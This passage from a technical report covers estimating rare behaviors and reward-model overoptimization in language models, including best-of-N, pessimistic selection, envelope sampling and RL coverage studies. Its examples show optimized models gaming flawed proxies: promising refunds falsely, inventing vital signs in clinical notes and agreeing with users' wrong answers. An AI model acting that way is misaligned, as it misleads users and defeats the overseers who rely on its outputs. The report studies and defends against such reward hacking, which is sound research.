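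Angell and colleagues tested the method on 313 harmful requests. With 1,000 responses per request, their estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples, and 500 responses were enough for rates of around one in 10,000. They excluded requests whose plain samples contained no harmful response, so the comparison provides little evidence about much lower rates.

They also found that small changes in wording greatly change the estimated rate. For one request, the estimate for the model Phi-4 was 5 in a trillion, but for a paraphrase it was 0.15%. The first estimate is far outside the range they could check, unlike the second. A team should therefore test several phrasings of the customer's question before concluding that the base model lacks a behavior.

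A newer method samples only from the original model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, periodically group unfinished responses by how promising they look, copy some from small groups and drop some from large ones. They adjust the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. On a small story-writing model, they estimated the rate of toxic stories for one prompt, which was about 1.2 in 100,000, using 14,336 samples per run:

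| Method | Average estimate (per 100,000) | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| Weighted ensemble, grouped by toxicity score only | 1.9 | 4.8 |
| Method of Angell and colleagues | 1.7 | 3.7 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.4 | 4.3 |

The best version grouped early text by the model's internal activations and later text by its toxicity score. It was about as precise as plain sampling with twice as many samples, but the standard deviation of its estimate was still larger than the rate being estimated. The other methods did worse than plain sampling in this test. At such low rates, a team may do as well by using its compute for more plain samples, which also require no extra software.

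### Extrapolating across prompts

Another way to learn about rare behavior is to measure success rates on many prompts and extrapolate the pattern. Jones and colleagues wanted to know how high the success rate would be on the most dangerous of n prompts, after testing a much smaller number. They took the ten highest rates in the test set, computed a score ψ = −log(−log p) for each, and fitted a straight line:

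log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the share of prompts with a score of at least ψ. Under this rule, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the top prompt by a constant. If the best of 100 prompts has a rate of one in 100 million and the best of 1,000 has one in a million, −log p shrinks by a quarter. The forecast is then one in 32,000 for the best of 10,000 prompts and one in 2,400 for the best of 100,000.

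Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous substances and used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for 10,000 to 90,000. For the probability of the fixed sentence, their average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude). Their forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the rest must have missed by more than a factor of 100 on average. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250. In a smaller experiment that sampled 100 to 500 responses per prompt and looked for the key word, the average error was only a factor of 1.5, probably because the highest rates were already large and had less room to vary.

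These forecasts concern the prompts where the behavior is most likely, which is useful for a safety team and might help a developer find prompts on which training could start. But a coverage gap occurs among the prompts where the base model almost never succeeds.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, studied that end. Earlier work had found that average success over many prompts follows a power law in the number of attempts:

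−log(average pass@k) ≈ a · k^(−b)

This was puzzling because the failure probability on any single prompt is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. The average can follow a power law because prompts differ in p. After k attempts, most of the unsolved prompts are those with p below roughly 1/k, so the curve depends on how many prompts have such low rates. Schaeffer and colleagues prove that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure probability follows a power law with exponent b. The converse also holds under mild conditions.

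If b is 0.3, for example, making ten times as many attempts halves the share of unsolved prompts. A base model that leaves 20% of prompts unsolved after 100 attempts leaves 10% after 1,000 and 5% after 10,000. Reaching 1% would take about two million attempts per prompt.

They checked the explanation on 128 math problems and 159 harmful requests. On each prompt, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, and the distribution of success rates across prompts usually had the predicted shape near zero. Llama 3 8B was the exception. It complied with every harmful request within the available attempts, it had no group of prompts with near-zero success rates, and its average failure rate fell faster than a power law.

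Schaeffer and colleagues also proposed estimating b by fitting a distribution to the success rates of individual prompts. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's relative error was about a tenth of that from fitting a line to the average curve. On real data, they compared the two estimates using all available samples, so they checked whether the estimates agreed but did not test a forecast.

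Kazdan and colleagues later tested how well such methods could use roughly one to 100 attempts per problem to predict success with up to 1,000. Fitting a line to the average curve sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The earlier distribution fit consistently underestimated pass@k at large k. A modified version, which fits a beta distribution directly to the counts of successes and attempts, came closest to the true values. Kazdan and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed by always giving the next attempt to a problem with the fewest successes so far, since easy problems have little effect on pass@k at large k.

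No fit can determine the success rates of prompts that have produced only failures. Suppose a fifth of the team's prompts show no success in 100 responses each. If their true success rate is 0.1%, average pass@10,000 is close to 100%, but if that rate is one in a trillion, the average stays near 80%. The data look almost the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on the shape the team assumes for the distribution near zero.

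### Counts for pass/fail behaviors, weights for graded rewards

For pass/fail behaviors, the number of successes is a better diagnostic than ESS or k-hat. When no sample succeeds, the count still gives an upper bound on the success probability p, whereas ESS and k-hat give a perfect score.

With a graded reward, the team must first choose a threshold for success, and the result depends heavily on that choice. If scores are normally distributed, 1,000 responses contain about 23 that are more than two standard deviations above the mean, but only one or two that are more than three above it. Counting successes also ignores how far each response exceeds the threshold, which affects its weight in the target policy. At s/β = 2, a response 3.5 standard deviations above the mean has 16 times the weight of one at 2.1, but both count equally with a threshold of two. ESS and k-hat account for these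 differences, and the team can compute both for every β without choosing a threshold.

When high-scoring responses are of a recognizable kind, counting them can supplement the weights. In the earlier example, ESS looked adequate even though the sample contained no corrections with store-credit advice. A separate count would have shown that they were missing.

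## When the reward is only a proxy for the desired behavior

ESS and k-hat use only the scores of the sampled responses, so they measure how well the base model covers whatever the reward favors. If the reward is a proxy, an accurate measure of coverage for the proxy can still be wrong for the behavior the team wants.

Suppose the refund team scores responses with a general-purpose reward model whose scores depend mostly on tone. The scores for one prompt are roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.5, and β is 0.5. By the earlier formulas, 1,000 responses then have an ESS of about 370 and a k-hat of 0.2 to 0.3, so both diagnostics pass. But the base model corrects the customer's mistake only once in 100,000 responses, whatever the tone. Optimization raises the average score by 0.5 but doesn't change the correction rate.

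The diagnostics can also warn when the base model covers the desired behavior well. Suppose the base model corrects the mistake in 30% of its responses, again regardless of tone, and the team lowers β to 0.17. ESS is now around 12 and k-hat is probably between 0.8 and 1.4, so both diagnostics warn. The warning is correct for the proxy's target, extremely polite responses, but it doesn't apply to corrections, because nine samples from the base model have a 96% chance of including at least one.

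If the true and proxy scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, optimizing the proxy raises the true score by ρ · s/β of its own standard deviations. ESS depends only on s/β, so at s/β = 1 it is about 370 whether the true score rises by a full standard deviation or not at all. Under the same assumption, if ρ is positive, the true score keeps rising as β shrinks. If stronger optimization makes responses worse, the two scores must be related differently among the highest-scoring responses.

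### Why best-of-N improves and then deteriorates

Suppose the base model corrects the mistake in 1% of its responses, and the reward model gives these a score of 1. It gives ordinary failures a score of 0. One response in 1,000 cheerfully tells the customer that the refund is on its way, and the reward model gives this false promise a score of 1.2. Best-of-N then returns:

| N | A correction | The false promise |
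|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 57% | 9.5% |
| 240 | 72% | 21% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Coverage of corrections is the same in every row. Up to about 240 samples, the main risk is that none of them contains a correction, but with more samples the main risk becomes that at least one contains a false promise.

Huang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they bound the loss of best-of-N relative to the target by

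C/N + √N · ε

where C is the coverage coefficient and ε is the proxy's typical error on base-model responses. The C/N term falls as more samples make a good response likelier. The other term rises because best-of-N has a coverage coefficient of its own, which is about N/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the discussion of coverage, the average error on the chosen responses can be as much as √(N/2) times ε, or 22 times at N = 1,000. The false promise comes close to this limit. The proxy's typical error in the example is only 0.038, but its average error on the responses that best-of-1,000 returns is 0.76, which is 20 times as large.

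With C = 16 and ε = 0.01, the bound is smallest near N = 200, at about 0.22. The unavoidable loss is of the order √(C · ε²), or 0.04. Looseness in the bound explains only part of this gap, because Huang and colleagues construct cases where no N brings the loss below the order of ε^(2/3), even if the developer knows both C and ε.

They tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, with about 20,000 responses per problem. With OASST, a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, accuracy first rose with N and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The following table gives the change in accuracy from a single sample to N = 8,192. ArmoRM is the largest of the four reward models tested, and the pessimistic method is their alternative to best-of-N.

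| Base model | Best-of-N, OASST | Pessimistic, OASST | Best-of-N, ArmoRM | Pessimistic, ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +4.2% | +63.7% | +53.2% |
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +0.9% | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| Llama-3-3B | −4.4% | +5.2% | +30.5% | +29.7% |
| Phi-3-Small | −3.1% | +0.3% | +5.9% | +4.8% |

For each base model, the responses and their coverage are the same in all four columns, so whether 8,192 samples help or hurt depends on the reward model. On one problem the researchers examined closely, ArmoRM gave its highest score to a correct response, so more samples could only help.

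### A pessimistic selection rule

The pessimistic method replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the coverage coefficient of the new policy. The target that results gives each response the weight

w(y) = max(0, (r̂(y) − λ)/b)

where b is the strength of the penalty and λ is the number that makes the weights average 1. The method works in three steps:

1. Draw N responses and find λ from their scores.
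2. Go through the responses and accept each one with a probability proportional to its weight.
3. Return the first accepted response.

These weights grow only linearly with the score, while weights under a KL penalty grow exponentially. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no response can become more than about 1/b times as likely as before. More samples bring the output closer to a fixed target instead of pushing it further into the tail. With b chosen well, the loss matches the lower bound mentioned earlier.

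In the false-promise example, b = 0.011 gives 89% corrections and 11% false promises for any large N, compared with 72% corrections for best-of-N at its best. At b = 0.1 the method is too conservative and returns a correction only 11% of the time. It can't distinguish rare good responses from rare overrated ones, so its protection against overrated responses also limits how often it returns a rare desired behavior.

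The table above also overstates the method's advantage over best-of-N, because Huang and colleagues report the method at the best b they found but best-of-N at a fixed, very large N. When they tuned N as well, the two methods performed about equally. They attribute this to their tasks, where answers are either right or wrong. Every correct answer can then have the same weight, and in that case theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

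### Judging by win rate

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion about best-of-N. They use pairwise comparisons to measure both the proxy's error and a method's success, which they define as its win rate against base-model responses. By these measures, well-tuned best-of-N is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

The two conclusions are compatible. In the cases where Huang and colleagues show that best-of-N fails, some rare responses have a very high true reward. Missing them lowers the average reward a lot but hardly changes the win rate, because a response that already beats 99% of base-model responses can raise its win rate by at most one percentage point. Win rate suits a chatbot that people compare side by side with another, but it is a poor measure for a team that needs the one response in 10,000 that contains a working proof, unless all other responses count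 as equal failures.

Even when measured by win rate, best-of-N gets worse if N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple fix, which is to draw N responses and return a random one from the top N/M. However large N is, no response can then become much more than M times as likely as before. In the example, M = 91 gives 91% corrections and 9% false promises. M still needs tuning, because M = 1,000 would return almost only false promises. Sriraman and Block prove that the pessimistic method's shortfall from the target's win rate can exceed this rule's by any factor, but they report no experiments.

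Their guarantee is weaker when the opponent in the comparison is a different model, such as a stronger commercial one. The loss they attribute to the proxy's errors can then grow by a factor of L, the maximum ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the base model's. L is usually extremely large for long responses.

### Errors among the highest scores

The false promise also spoils the KL-penalized target. The share of corrections under π* is:

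| β | Optimizing the true reward | Optimizing the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 15% |

Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive an exact formula for this loss. Let e = r̂ − r* be the proxy's error on a response. Since exp(r̂/β) equals exp(r*/β) · exp(e/β), optimizing the proxy amounts to taking the ideal target π* and reweighting it by exp(e/β). Their result is then equivalent to

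loss = −Cov_{π*}(r*, u), with u = exp(e/β) / E_{π*}[exp(e/β)]

An error that is the same for every response cancels out. The damage comes from overrating bad responses, and it grows exponentially as β falls. At β = 0.1, an error of 1.2 multiplies a response's weight by about 163,000. Underrating good responses is usually less harmful. If the proxy scores half of all corrections too low, optimization can still find the other half.

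We can therefore infer little about the loss from a small average error on base-model responses. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the loss is at most a constant times this average error, but the worst-case constant for rewards up to 1 is exp(2/β)/β, which is nearly five billion at β = 0.1.

Averaging several reward models helps if their errors are independent. If one of five models scores the false promise at 1.2 and the others score it at 0, the average is 0.24, which multiplies the promise's weight by 11 instead of 163,000. If all five make the same error, averaging doesn't reduce it. Reward models fine-tuned from the same base model may well share errors. The researchers ran no experiments on this part because others had already documented both effects.

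The amount of human feedback behind a proxy limits how far optimization can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model each response's true reward as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that M pairwise comparisons and a KL divergence of K can raise the average true reward by at most

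σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the share of responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With p = 1 and 300,000 comparisons, moving beyond a KL divergence of about 13 cannot raise this ceiling. Ten times as many comparisons would extend the useful range by only 2.3.

The experiments used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human raters. Proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters were trained on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. The predicted form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results. The logarithm is probably more reliable than the number 13, because p is unknown in practice and the bound assumes that a comparison gives no information about responses outside it, whereas a real reward model generalizes to similar responses.

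### The tail of the reward and the tail of the weights

*Best-of-Tails* chooses between bold and cautious selection separately for each prompt, based on how the proxy scores are distributed. It scales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and assumes that the chance of falling within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). A large κ means that many responses score close to the maximum, and a small κ means that almost none do. The Hill estimator, a standard tool for studying extremes, estimates κ from the K highest scores:

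κ-hat = (1/K) · Σ_i log[(1 − r_(K+1)) / (1 − r_(i))]

where r_(i) is the i-th highest score and K is about √N. The method converts the estimate to a number

α = 1 + κ-hat/(κ-hat + κ₀)

and draws one of the N responses with probability proportional to [1 + (α − 1)r/β]^(1/(α−1)). Near α = 1 this weight is the exponential of soft best-of-N, and at α = 2 it is linear in the score, as in the pessimistic method but without the cutoff λ. The constant κ₀ is the median estimate over all prompts.

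The paper calls the scores heavy-tailed when κ is large, which can be confusing next to k-hat. A heavy tail of the reward, in this sense, means that top scores are common. A heavy tail of the weights means that a few responses dominate the total, which happens when top scores are rare. With 1,000 responses and β = 0.04, the two measures disagree about which prompt is the dangerous one:

| Proxy scores on the prompt | κ | α, with κ₀ = 0.1 | k-hat of exp(r/β) |
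|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.9 (cautious) | around or below 0 |
| 96% below 0.15, a few much higher | 0.05 | 1.3 (bold) | about 0.8 to 1.1 |

k-hat is a check on estimates, and it shows that those for the second prompt would rest on a handful of responses. *Best-of-Tails* is about selection, and it recommends boldness there because cautious weights would almost never pick one of the rare high-scoring responses. That advice is good only if those responses deserve their scores, which can't be determined from the shape of the score distribution.

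In tests with four reward models, the adaptive rule reached higher true rewards than the pessimistic method and largely avoided the decline of best-of-N up to N = 1,024. The tests used three base models on math problems and multiple-choice questions and a fourth on open-ended instructions. According to the paper, κ-hat is noisy with fewer than 50 responses and can be misleading when the scores have several separate peaks. Because κ-hat describes only the proxy's scores, it is not suitable as a coverage test.

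### Checking the proxy before training

The team has to judge some high-scoring responses by the true criterion to learn whether they deserve their scores. It should begin with the responses that carry the most weight. In a typical sample of 1,000 from the example, the ten corrections and one false promise hold 99.7% of the weight at β = 0.1. Reading those 11 responses exposes the problem, whereas 11 responses chosen at random would include the false promise only about 1% of the time.

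With these labels, the team can forecast the true reward under the proxy's target. The reward-gain estimator described earlier can weight responses by one reward and evaluate them by another, so the forecast is Σ_i v_i r*_i, with v_i from the proxy and r*_i from the labels. Here it gives 57%, although the forecast based on the proxy alone is an average score of 1.08. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, the unlabeled responses can change the forecast by at most their share of the weight, 0.3%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues suggest using such forecasts to choose among candidate reward models without training on any of them.

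The team can also compute ESS for the products v_i r*_i. In the tone example, the ESS of the weights is about 370, but a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain no correction, so every product is zero and the forecast is based on no successes. The products' ESS should supplement the ordinary ESS, not replace it. In the false-promise example, the ten corrections give the products an ESS of 10, while the weights have an ESS of only 4.7 because the false promise makes up so much of the denominator. The lower number is safer to report. In the reverse of the tone example, where the base model often corrects the mistake but is far from the proxy's target, the team should drop the proxy's weights and count corrections.

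All of these checks share a weakness, which is that 37% of samples of 1,000 contain no false promise. In those samples the labels look perfect and the forecast is 99.6%. Dandapanthula and colleagues address this with a method they call envelope sampling. They consider a developer who can afford true labels h for n responses, uses them to turn a proxy j into a corrected reward r, and then optimizes r. If the labeled responses come from a distribution ρ, the final policy's shortfall in true reward minus KL penalty is at most

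(1/2β) · D · Var_ρ(h − r)

where D is the largest ratio between the probability of any response under ρ and its probability under the policies that lie between optimizing r and optimizing h, with the latter in the numerator. When ρ is the base model, D can be enormous, because optimization favors responses that the base model rarely produces.

The envelope distribution minimizes the worst value of D. Its probability for each response is proportional to the highest probability that optimization could give that response under any plausible reward, meaning any reward within a chosen distance of the proxy. In practice, the developer samples from a model already optimized against the uncorrected proxy and accepts its rarer outputs at a higher rate. Without that adjustment, the developer could end up labeling only the kind of response that the proxy overrates most. The method therefore requires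 a trial optimization, but it can find overrated responses that a sample from the base model would miss.

Dandapanthula and colleagues tested it on clinical notes. Qwen3-4B wrote notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a larger model scored them for completeness, which rewarded invented vital signs. A third model revised the scoring instructions after seeing eight notes with reference labels. After training on the revised scores, the results were:

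| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Reference quality |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Labels on base-model notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Labels on envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope labels prevented the harm but barely improved quality. The reference labels also came from a language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, and not from physicians.

A second experiment varied only which answers were labeled. A model answered trivia questions after a user had stated a wrong answer, and the judge rewarded agreement with the user. The model was wrong 3.1% of the time before optimization and 37.7% after optimizing against the judge. Labeling 256 base-model answers left the error rate above 33%, while labeling 256 answers drawn from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Finding all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the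 base model. The setting was favorable because each question had only two possible answers and the researchers could compute every probability exactly.

The guarantee assumes that the true reward and the corrected reward both lie within the chosen distance of the proxy, which the researchers concede a developer usually cannot verify. A proxy that ignores the desired behavior, like the reward model that reacts to tone, may well be farther than that from the true reward. Counting corrections in the base model's own responses takes the team far less work and would expose that problem at once.

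## Whether base-model coverage predicts what training achieves

The refund team found ten corrections among 1,000 responses, which is enough to work out what best-of-N would return. Reinforcement learning is harder to forecast because it changes the model that produces the responses. Some researchers hold that training mainly amplifies what the base model already samples, which would make a count of successes a good guide to the limits of training. Others hold that training also builds behaviors the base model practically never samples, so a count of zero might not matter much.

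### The case for amplification

The best-known evidence for amplification comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared the pass@k of models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of math problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at k = 128 than its trained counterpart. Results for code and for math problems with images followed the same pattern.

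A model can reach a correct answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had solved 25 such problems, each in fewer than 5% of its attempts, and had produced at least one sound derivation for 24 of them. The trained model had sound derivations for 23 of 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's results on GSM8K.

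A trained model can score higher than its base model at k = 1 but lower at k = 256 if training raises the success rate on some problems and lowers it on others. Suppose a base model solves every problem in 2% of attempts. After training, it solves 60% of the problems in 90% of attempts and the rest in 0.1% of attempts. Pass@1 rises from 2% to 54%, but pass@256 falls from 99% to 69%. Yue and colleagues observed this pattern during training, when pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell.

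The fall in pass@256 is not a consequence of poor coverage. With a pass/fail reward, the target policy π* succeeds on a prompt with probability

pR / (1 − p + pR), with R = exp(1/β)

which is higher than p for every p between 0 and 1. At β = 0.1, a prompt with a success rate of 0.1% would rise to 96%. So a training run that lowers the success rate on some prompts has missed its target there. Yue and colleagues also found that six training algorithms all left pass@1 more than 40 percentage points below the base model's pass@256. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, trained models also fell well short of the estimated limit. Good coverage doesn't guarantee that training will make use of it.

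By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a stronger model's solutions, a method called distillation, scored well above its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tried. They concluded that distillation can add new reasoning patterns but that current reinforcement learning does not. They left open whether a model given much longer reinforcement learning could overtake its base model.

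Amplifying answers with a reward also differs from making a model more confident in its usual answers. Suppose the base model gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 1% of the time. Raising these probabilities to the fourth power, as some sharpening methods do, makes the wrong answer about 13 million times as likely as the right one, up from 60 times. A reward can favor the right answer even though it is rare. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) compared the two approaches in the same training framework. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct reached 66.9% on a set of 500 math problems when the reward was correctness. When the reward was the base model's own probability for the response, accuracy peaked at 63.5% and then fell to 19.6%, because the most likely responses tended to be very short. The gap was larger on harder competition problems.

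### The case for extension

Other researchers test whether training can combine skills that a model has only used separately. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first taught models individual functions and withheld their combinations. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability transferred to new settings. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a similar experiment with symbol-rewriting rules and a fully known pretraining distribution. A model rewarded only for its final answer learned to solve held-out problems that the original model rarely solved, even with far more samples. When the model was instead fine-tuned on its own successful samples, a simpler method, its performance improved early and then plateaued.

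Attempts to find the same effect elsewhere have had mixed results:

- *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. After fine-tuning on two-part chains, reinforcement learning greatly improved performance on chains of three to five parts. Without any chains in the fine-tuning data, it brought no improvement, although the model could solve the individual parts.
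- *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on separate math skills. Accuracy on each skill often exceeded 69%, but in almost all cases the models failed on problems that needed two skills together. Accuracy on problems that called for a new strategy mostly stayed near zero.
- *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the individual skills, while training on individual skills did not reliably produce the combination.

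Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) give a different argument for extension in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning directly to each checkpoint saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, reinforcement learning raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18% and also raised pass@32 substantially. When they first fine-tuned a checkpoint on worked solutions, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that amplification without extension results from the fine-tuning, which has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

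This explanation fits their own experiments better than those of Yue and colleagues, whose math runs also started from pretrained models without a separate fine-tuning stage. The choice of k probably explains part of the disagreement. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, it will fail to solve it in 85% of batches of 32 attempts, but in only 28% of batches of 256. Training that makes such a problem easy therefore raises pass@32 a lot, even though the base model could already solve it occasionally. Bansal and colleagues did not report the larger values of k at which Yue and colleagues saw base models solve more problems than the trained ones.

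Some runs from early checkpoints also failed. For checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the reported gains come from the runs that improved. A team starting from such a checkpoint might need several attempts.

### Changing the initial probability

Comparisons between models cannot show that coverage causes training to succeed, because models differ in many other ways. Clay and colleagues changed the coverage directly in the movie-quotation experiment from the start of this report. To raise a model's probability of producing the quotation, they fine-tuned it on a mixture of 20% that quotation and 80% other movie quotations. To suppress the probability, they trained the model to make the quotation less likely. They then gave every version the same reinforcement learning as before:

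| Version | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, raised | 42.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2-7B, raised | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, raised | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, raised | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2-7B, unmodified | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, unmodified | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, unmodified | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B, unmodified | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| All four models, suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% |

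Training worked at 3.52% and above and failed at 0.31% and below. At 0.48% the result was in between, although Clay and colleagues describe that run as a complete failure. They tested nothing between 0.48% and 3.52%, so the experiment doesn't show where training starts to work reliably. The five zeros come from 10,000 samples each, so the true rates are below about 0.03%.

The raised versions are the most convincing evidence. Qwen3-8B went from no success to complete success after fine-tuning made the quotation common. The suppressed versions are harder to interpret, because training a model away from a text can also damage related abilities.

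In a second experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to solve a single competition problem, which asks for the number of integer pairs that satisfy an equation. This time the researchers also tried a reward with partial credit. A language model graded each attempt, giving credit for any of five key steps in the known solution.

| Version | Without reinforcement learning | Pass/fail reward | Partial credit |
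|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 26.6% | 85.9% | 86.7% |
| Unmodified | 3.92% | 10.2% | 92.2% |
| Suppressed | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The unmodified model started at almost the same rate as Qwen2-7B in the quotation task, but training with the pass/fail reward brought it to only 10.2% instead of 99.9%. Its starting rate comes from 128 samples, so it could be anywhere from about 1.3% to 8.9%. Even so, a team can't use the 3.5% from the first experiment as a threshold for its own task.

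Clay and colleagues' results show that partial credit can help reinforcement learning teach behaviors that are rare in the base model, though they present them as evidence that it can teach behaviors with vanishing probability. At a success rate of 3.92%, the base model would solve the problem at least once in 128 attempts about 99% of the time, so Yue and colleagues would also have counted it as solvable. Partial credit also raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50% on the quotation, but that model had started at 0.48%. Only the suppressed model started with no observed successes, and partial credit taught it some of the intermediate steps but never produced a correct answer.

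### Testing the parts of a behavior

A model that never produces a whole behavior may still be able to produce each of its parts. For the refund team, the parts could be noticing the customer's mistake, correcting it politely and suggesting store credit. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes measuring both the whole behavior and its parts. The tester samples complete responses to estimate the success rate for the whole behavior. To test the parts, the tester supplies the preceding steps, asks for one step at a time, and records the success rate of the weakest step.

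Qu distinguishes three situations. If the model succeeds at the parts of a task and sometimes at the whole task, reinforcement learning can amplify the successes. If it succeeds only at the parts, it needs help combining them. If it also fails at a part, it probably needs to learn that part first, for example from demonstrations.

The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Each problem required two to four operations, including both kinds. Qu fine-tuned three small models on the separate operations until they performed each almost perfectly. Some versions then received 100 or 300 examples of combined operations. All versions went through the same reinforcement learning, with a reward only for a fully correct solution. The table shows accuracy on held-out problems before and after reinforcement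 learning:

| Model | No combined examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

The two Qwen models had mastered both parts, so multiplying their success rates on the parts would have predicted near-perfect accuracy on the combination. But before reinforcement learning, none of the three models produced a correct combination in 9,600 attempts.

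Gemma learned anyway, possibly because it could already solve a few of the training prompts. The training logs record that before reinforcement learning began, it had solved six of the 2,000 prompts at least once in 64 attempts each, or roughly one success in 21,000 responses. At this rate, a test with 9,600 responses would contain no success about 64% of the time. The zero on the held-out problems was therefore unsurprising, and it was a false alarm because training would draw many more samples.

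Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Qu trained other versions on only the first operation, then on 300 examples that combined both. These versions failed almost every isolated test of the second operation but used it correctly in some complete solutions. They solved held-out problems in 0.1% to 0.5% of attempts before reinforcement learning and 17% to 40% after it. Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not establish whether testing the parts improves predictions beyond counting complete successes.

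For the refund team, the parts are probably more useful for deciding what to do after a count of zero. If the model can finish a correction once someone writes its first few words, a few demonstrations may be enough. If it can't recognize the mistake even when asked directly, the team should probably teach it the refund policy first.

### Predicting which starting point will do best

Developers often fine-tune a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning, and must choose among several fine-tuned versions. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested how well measurements before reinforcement learning predict results after it. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and measured accuracy on seven math benchmarks.

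The fine-tuned version with the highest accuracy was often not the best after reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on the shortest solutions improved accuracy quickly, but these models gained less from reinforcement learning and finished behind models trained on a random selection. Making up to eight passes over the same examples instead of two also raised accuracy at first but lowered final accuracy.

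Pass@64 was a better guide. The table gives the rank correlation between each measurement and final accuracy, where 1 means that both put the models in the same order:

| What varied between versions | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama3-8B | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama3-8B | 0.69 | 0.94 |
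| Choice of examples | Mistral-NeMo-12B | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 may have an advantage because it counts a problem the model solves 5% of the time almost as fully as one it always solves. It therefore measures how many problems the model solves often enough for training to reinforce. Cross-entropy on held-out solutions did nearly as well when only the amount and repetition of data varied, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.90. But it could not be used to compare versions trained on different kinds of examples, since each kind would need its own held-out set.

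These correlations compare versions of the same model, so they don't show that pass@64 is useful for choosing between different models, such as Llama and Mistral. Kang and colleagues also left a third model, Qwen3-4B, out of the predictive tests. Its accuracy after reinforcement learning was nearly the same whatever fine-tuning data it had received, so there was little variation to predict.

Bansal and colleagues compared their pretraining checkpoints and found that those with a higher pass@k before training generally had a higher pass@k afterwards, on both GSM8K and a harder set of competition problems. They propose pass@k as a test of whether training will help that takes little compute, but they don't report how accurate its predictions are. A model can also start and finish higher without gaining more. A model four times as large, pretrained on the same data, started and finished higher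 than the small model on the competition problems, but its gain was no larger. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to the small model's pretraining increased its gain substantially.

### Predicting which problems will improve

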